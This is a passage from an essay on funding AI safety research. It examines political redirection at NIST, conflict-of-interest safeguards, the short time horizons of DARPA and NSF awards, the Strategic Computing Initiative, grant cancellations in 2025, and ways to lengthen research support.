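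The White House went further in July. According to Brookings, it used the AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. President Trump also banned agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots show partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reports that his order defined this bias through examples that included diversity programmes and critical race theory. A researcher who tested only for these examples would miss a chatbot biased in the other direction.

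Elected governments are entitled to set research priorities, and the earlier language on discrimination was also a political choice. Spending less on fairness research is ordinary policy. Political direction becomes more like capture when officials remove words or findings instead of moving money, or when they extend their instructions to work that others pay for. If the reports are accurate, NIST's revision did both, because it listed terms to delete and applied to consortium members, who cover their own costs. Members could still study fairness outside the consortium.

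Deleting a term does not always end the work it described. A lending model that wrongly rejects good borrowers from one neighbourhood is inaccurate as well as unfair, so a scientist could still study it as a measurement problem. To judge the effect of the deletion, outsiders would need to know which projects stopped, and NIST has published too little about the consortium's work for them to tell.

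Misinformation research, for example, has survived in a narrower form. The consortium's BENGAL group still works on it, but NIST describes the aim as making language models useful for intelligence analysis. Research on how a model might mislead voters has no obvious place on the list.

Britain made a similar change when it dropped "safety" from its institute's name, saying that the institute would no longer focus on bias or AI-driven disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). Officials in both countries now mostly justify this research by its value to national security. That favours research on cyberattacks, weapons and systems that escape control, and leaves less room for studying harms to workers, consumers and minorities, or for asking whether the armed forces should use AI for a given task.

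The security argument may also have protected some research. The American institute faced deep staff cuts in early 2025 but survived under its new name, with security testing at the centre of its work. The Action Plan included interpretability, control and robustness, largely because the Pentagon needs AI it can rely on. How much the argument helped is uncertain. Fortune notes that Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing, so the institute may have survived mainly because he liked it.

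### Which safeguards work

Recusal excludes useful expertise, and the loss can be measured. In 2017 the economist Danielle Li published a study of grant review at the National Institutes of Health that, unlike the DARPA study, included rejected applications. Reviewers were biased in favour of applicants who worked in their own area, but they were also better at judging those applicants' proposals. On balance, their expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. An agency that removed everyone with a connection could therefore fund worse research, especially in a field as small as AI safety. This result makes DARPA's narrower rule for managers on loan easier to defend.

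Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy but can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. This was a laboratory game, but it suggests that publishing a list of corporate advisers is not sufficient protection against capture.

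The evidence for letting researchers choose the problem is better. The US Air Force ran conventional competitions for small firms, in which it specified what it wanted, alongside open ones, in which firms proposed their own ideas. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) found that open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's use of the resulting technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology and made firms more likely to keep returning to the same programme for money. Open competitions attracted newer firms, but this did not fully explain the difference.

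An open call also reduces the influence of anyone who helped write a list of challenges, since applicants can ignore the list. AI Forge could reserve a share of each cycle for problems that universities propose. The Air Force was funding small companies with products to sell, so university scientists might not see the same gain.

Publishing a study's main measure in advance makes it harder for a sponsor or researcher to pick a flattering one afterwards. Among large heart-disease trials funded by the US government, 57% of those published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure beforehand, the figure fell to 8%. Other things also changed, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat, but the drop is large enough that a sponsor of AI safety research should want teams to register their tests before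 running them.

These safeguards do little against political redirection, because the officials who would enforce them work for the government giving the instructions. A president can replace agencies' scientific integrity policies, as President Trump did in May 2025. Congress can require by law that a subject be funded, which is harder to undo, as it did when it set aside part of SEMATECH's money for cleaner manufacturing. Charities and other governments can also fund research that the federal government drops, but they cannot order a federal agency to share its data or test its own systems.

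## Short time horizons and unstable support

Several limits can combine to end a programme too soon, even if nobody has captured it. DARPA's programme managers leave after a few years, Congress votes money one year at a time, teams have to meet milestones, and some awards, including AI Forge's, last only twelve months. If a manager on a four-year term spends a year designing a programme and choosing the teams, the researchers have at most three years before a successor with other interests takes over.

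Even multi-year awards often depend on the yearly budget, because agencies pay them in instalments and promise the later ones only if Congress provides the money. When Congress misses its budget deadline, as it usually does, agencies generally carry on at the previous year's level and can't start new programmes. Milestones also shorten time horizons, since a team that faces a review next spring will prefer work that can show a result by then.

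### Which research suffers

A year is enough to test a newly released model, repeat someone else's experiment, build a benchmark or turn a working method into a usable tool. In such projects, the team knows roughly what it has to do at the start, and engineers can move to another project when the money ends.

Theoretical research is harder to fit into a year. A mathematician may spend months on an approach that fails and have nothing to show at a review except a better understanding of the problem. AI systems can now do much of the proving, but somebody still has to work out which statements about a model are worth proving.

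Some studies of people also need years. For example, researchers would have to follow the same doctors over time to learn whether those who rely on an AI adviser gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes. One-year awards are just as poor a fit for doctoral students, whose degrees take about five years.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA has tried a long AI programme before, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 and aimed to produce intelligent machines by improving chips, computer designs and AI software together. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, puts its cost at just over $1 billion over ten years.

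Its founders disagreed about deadlines from the start. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop the underlying technology and see what uses became possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for specific products with dates attached. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* presents this approach as a condition of getting a bigger budget. DARPA therefore promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an AI assistant for pilots and the Navy battle-management software.

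*A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) describes how the deadlines had mixed effects. Martin Marietta, the main contractor for the vehicle, pressed DARPA for exact intermediate targets and then met them with as little new technology as it could. But the pressure to put software into real vehicles early also let Carnegie Mellon University prove it could combine research with practical engineering. The manager of the pilot's assistant thought DARPA got a less intelligent system because it demanded a mature prototype too soon.

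The programme's leaders also kept changing. DARPA had seven directors in those ten years, one of them acting, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. One official planned to have a single contractor combine the AI components, but left before he had fully developed the idea. The next head of the computing office rearranged the programme's categories, then spent much of his two years trying to win back money lost in the budget cuts of 1986 and 1987. Although the original plan needed expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning with rules, his successor withdrew support from them because they were making little progress.

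By the early 1990s DARPA had shifted its focus to very fast computers for scientific problems. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, almost unnoticed according to Roland and Shiman. DARPA had cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, but the Navy got two useful planning systems, and the speech-recognition and language work met or exceeded its 1983 targets. The programme also helped show that computers with many processors working in parallel were practical.

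Roland and Shiman think staff turnover alone was enough to disrupt such an ambitious plan. But they doubt that any plan could have succeeded, because DARPA was trying to schedule when to combine parts that nobody had yet invented. Steadier support would probably have produced more useful components, but not a thinking machine in 1993.

DARPA also withdrew its funding for the history before the historians had finished, though it had commissioned the work. The official responsible reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies.

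### The dispute over university computing

The argument about short horizons returned under Anthony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2009. Figures DARPA gave Congress show that its spending on computer science rose from $546 million in fiscal year 2001 to $583 million in 2004, while the amount that went directly to universities fell by 43%. DARPA's explanations are in the record of the House Committee on Science's hearing *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005).

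| University computing work | 2001 | 2004 | DARPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $67 million | $14 million | The programme moved from research to building machines |
| Intelligent software | About $28 million | About $8 million | The tools moved into applications |
| Information security | $20 million | $4 million | More of the work became secret |
| Predicting terrorist threats | $11–12 million | Nothing | Congress cancelled the programme |
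| All university computing | $214 million | $123 million | |

DARPA's fifth reason was that it had greatly increased its secret computing work, none of which went to universities. The four cuts in the table add up to about $100 million, slightly more than the total fall, so DARPA's funding for other university work must have grown a little. Nearly three-quarters of the $100 million was in the first two rows, where DARPA had moved from research towards products.

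The critics objected that DARPA wasn't starting enough long-term research to replace what had matured, not that it was finishing products. Edward Lazowska and David Patterson, two leading computer scientists, complained in *Science* that DARPA now decided every 12 to 18 months whether a project should continue, kept more research secret, and restricted foreigners' participation. Leonard Kleinrock, a pioneer of the network that became the internet, turned down DARPA's support because he could have employed only American graduate students.

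Researchers who gave up on DARPA could apply to NSF, where the success rate for computing proposals had dropped to 16%. The committee's staff couldn't tell how much of that drop DARPA had caused, because computer science departments had also been hiring quickly.

Tether replied that nothing fundamental had changed. DARPA was giving universities about $450 million a year across all subjects, plus perhaps $75 million through other contractors, and its budget for basic research had tripled since 1999. He had noticed many university websites advertising multidisciplinary work, and suggested that the computing money had gone to such projects. He also pointed out that the critics had not said what research was going undone.

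The Computing Research Association's *Chronicle of Higher Ed Article on Computer Science Hearing, and Some Thoughts* (2005) answered that multidisciplinary work was not among the five reasons DARPA had given. The association represents computing researchers and so had an interest in the matter, but it was right about this. Regina Dugan, Tether's successor, told Congress in 2010 that DARPA's funding of research universities had fallen by about half in real terms between 2001 and 2008.

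Tether's last point is harder to answer because nobody can list the inventions that a lost grant would have produced. But he had weakened his own case in 2003 by telling the committee that DARPA was "more idea limited right now than we are funding limited". A shortage of ideas is a reason to fund more early research.

DARPA still took some risks in those years. It ran the first big contests for self-driving cars, and Gilliam notes that one manager, Geoff Ling, won support for artificial arms that people could control with their brains. The arms project was extremely ambitious, but it had an obvious use for soldiers wounded in Iraq and Afghanistan. Basic research on computer security was harder to justify in wartime.

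### Evidence for patience

The best evidence that longer support leads to better research comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with similar scientists on ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

The institute appoints researchers for about five years and typically renews them at least once. It chooses people and lets them change their projects. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops receives money for another two years while looking for other funding. An NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and pays for a project the scientist described in advance. Reviewers are less forgiving when the project fails.

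The researchers followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared this group with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to winners whose records resembled those of the institute's appointees. In one version of the method, a prize winner with an estimated 50% chance of selection counts as one person, and one with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person.

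The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than their counterparts, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment, and they moved on to newer topics. This pattern fits the idea that patient funding encourages exploration, since people who take more risks should have more hits and more flops.

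The institute may also have picked better scientists. The weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records, such as earlier papers and NIH funding. The institute also gave its scientists generous budgets and a famous name, which may have attracted citations and good students. Because it combined long appointments with freedom, lenient reviews and expert advice, the study can't show how much the length of appointments alone contributed.

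The results apply only partly to AI safety. The institute chose people who had already run successful laboratories, and a young field has fewer of them. Even the ordinary NIH grants, the shorter awards in the study, lasted at least three times as long as an AI Forge project, so the study provides no evidence about twelve-month awards.

In 1980, NIH reviewers told the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on it anyway, had strong evidence within four years that it could work, and later shared a Nobel Prize. With a one-year grant, he would probably have had to follow the reviewers' advice.

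### If the models change every few months

The case for short awards is stronger in AI than in biology. Mice have changed little since 1980, but a language model may no longer be in use by the end of a five-year study of it. An agency that makes one-year awards can drop such projects and renew the good ones.

Renewable one-year awards are less secure than a single long award. A team needs four renewals to work for five years. If each application has an 80% chance of success, the team has a 41% chance of lasting that long. To raise that chance to 80%, the agency would have to approve about 95% of renewals, and the team would still spend part of every year applying.

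Whether long projects really go out of date is something that the older safety programmes can help to answer.

| Work | What still holds | What has dated |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS, on software that resists hackers | The proofs, for the software they cover | The amount of expert labour they needed |
| XAI, on explaining AI decisions | Explanations help people mainly when the task is hard | Heat maps, which reveal little about a long written answer |
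| Defences against adversarial examples | Testers must design new attacks for each defence | Most of the early defences |
| Checking small neural networks | The mathematical guarantees | The tools' reach, since they can't handle large language models |
| TrojAI, on hidden backdoors | Testing detectors on models that their inventors haven't seen | Detectors that depend on a backdoor producing a fixed phrase |

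Mathematics, testing methods and findings about people have lasted better than techniques built for one kind of model. These are only a few cases, and lasting findings are easier to remember than forgotten ones, but they suggest that theory, which short awards hurt most, is also among the work least likely to go out of date. Short awards are well suited to work that will go out of date quickly, such as a study of how one company's current model responds to an attack.

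The argument from fast change also conflates how long support lasts with how long the plan stays fixed. Joshua Elliott's DARPA team, which switched to a large language model partway through its programme, needed both the time and the permission to change. The Howard Hughes scientists also had both. A five-year grant for a specific question that lets researchers choose new models to study as they appear would avoid most of the problem.

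### Sudden cancellation

Longer awards don't protect laboratories from sudden cancellation, because a laboratory can plan around one year of assured funding but not around a five-year award that may end at any time.

In April 2025 NSF began ending grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, particularly those on diversity and misinformation. It ended well over a thousand within a few months and told researchers they could not appeal to the agency. A programme manager may stop a team for missing its milestones, but these researchers could not have kept their grants by doing better work. Students who had planned several years of work around a grant had to find other support or leave.

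The courts have offered limited protection. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. But in August, in a case about NIH grants, the Supreme Court indicated that challenges to grant terminations generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but can't normally make an agency restart a project. By the time a laboratory wins compensation there, its staff may have left. Also in August, President Trump told agencies to add terms to their grants that would let them end awards for convenience.

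Large institutions can lose federal support too. The Biden administration had chosen Natcast, a new nonprofit, to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research centre. In August 2025 the Commerce Department broke with Natcast, said that the previous administration had set it up unlawfully, and announced that it would take back up to $7.4 billion. Natcast soon laid off most of its staff. The CHIPS and Science Act required the centre but did not name Natcast as its operator, so the law gave Natcast little protection.

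Governments sometimes have good reason to cancel research. Congress ended DARPA's work on predicting terrorist threats because it was worried about mass surveillance. Banning all cancellations would therefore go too far, but agencies could do much more to protect the people whose work they stop.

### What could lengthen the horizon

A two-year wind-down like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's is probably the cheapest protection. Suppose a fund supports 50 laboratories on five-year awards, reviews ten each year and drops two of them. With a two-year wind-down at full funding, it would support four extra laboratories at any time, adding about 8% to its costs. Most doctoral students in the dropped laboratories would have time to finish or move.

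An agency can protect awards from later budget cuts by committing all the money at the start, but switching to this method means making fewer new awards for several years. Suppose the same 50 laboratories each receive $200,000 a year, or $10 million in all, in yearly instalments. If the agency begins to commit the full $1 million for each new five-year award, it can afford only two new awards in the first year instead of ten, because it still owes instalments to 40 laboratories. It could make 30 new awards over five years instead of 50, and ten a year after that. Full commitment also wouldn't prevent a termination like NSF's, since universities generally collect grant money as they spend it and the agency can keep the rest.

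Follow-on funding covers the period after a programme ends, when a result may work but have no user. Before a project started, Tether often required one of the armed services to promise to fund the next stage if the research met its targets, a promise Gilliam calls a "budget wedge". This gives a team the prospect of further funding, but it also lets the customer block ideas it doesn't yet want, and much AI safety research has no customer to make such a promise.

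An agency that wants a DARPA technology can also adopt it too quickly. Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham (2019), in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, describe how the Army rushed Future Combat System, a plan for robotic ground forces that began with DARPA, into full development. The Army spent about $20 billion before the Pentagon cancelled it. For safety research, it might be better for DARPA to set aside a small sum for maintaining tools and for NSF to let successful teams compete for longer grants.

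Standing institutes offer the longest time horizon. In the 1960s DARPA gave large block grants to computing centres at a few universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and let them spend some of the money on their own interests. Those centres trained many of the people who built the field. NSF's AI institutes, which typically receive up to $20 million over five years, are a smaller modern version. Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers, so it can keep a team together when a project ends.

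An institute is harder to close than a grant, even when the institute performs badly. Regular outside reviews would help, provided they were several years apart. After Natcast, the founders of an American institute would also want Congress to name the organisation in law and give it its own budget. They would need to keep some money for outsiders, because researchers outside the favoured universities complained in the 1960s that DARPA had overlooked them.
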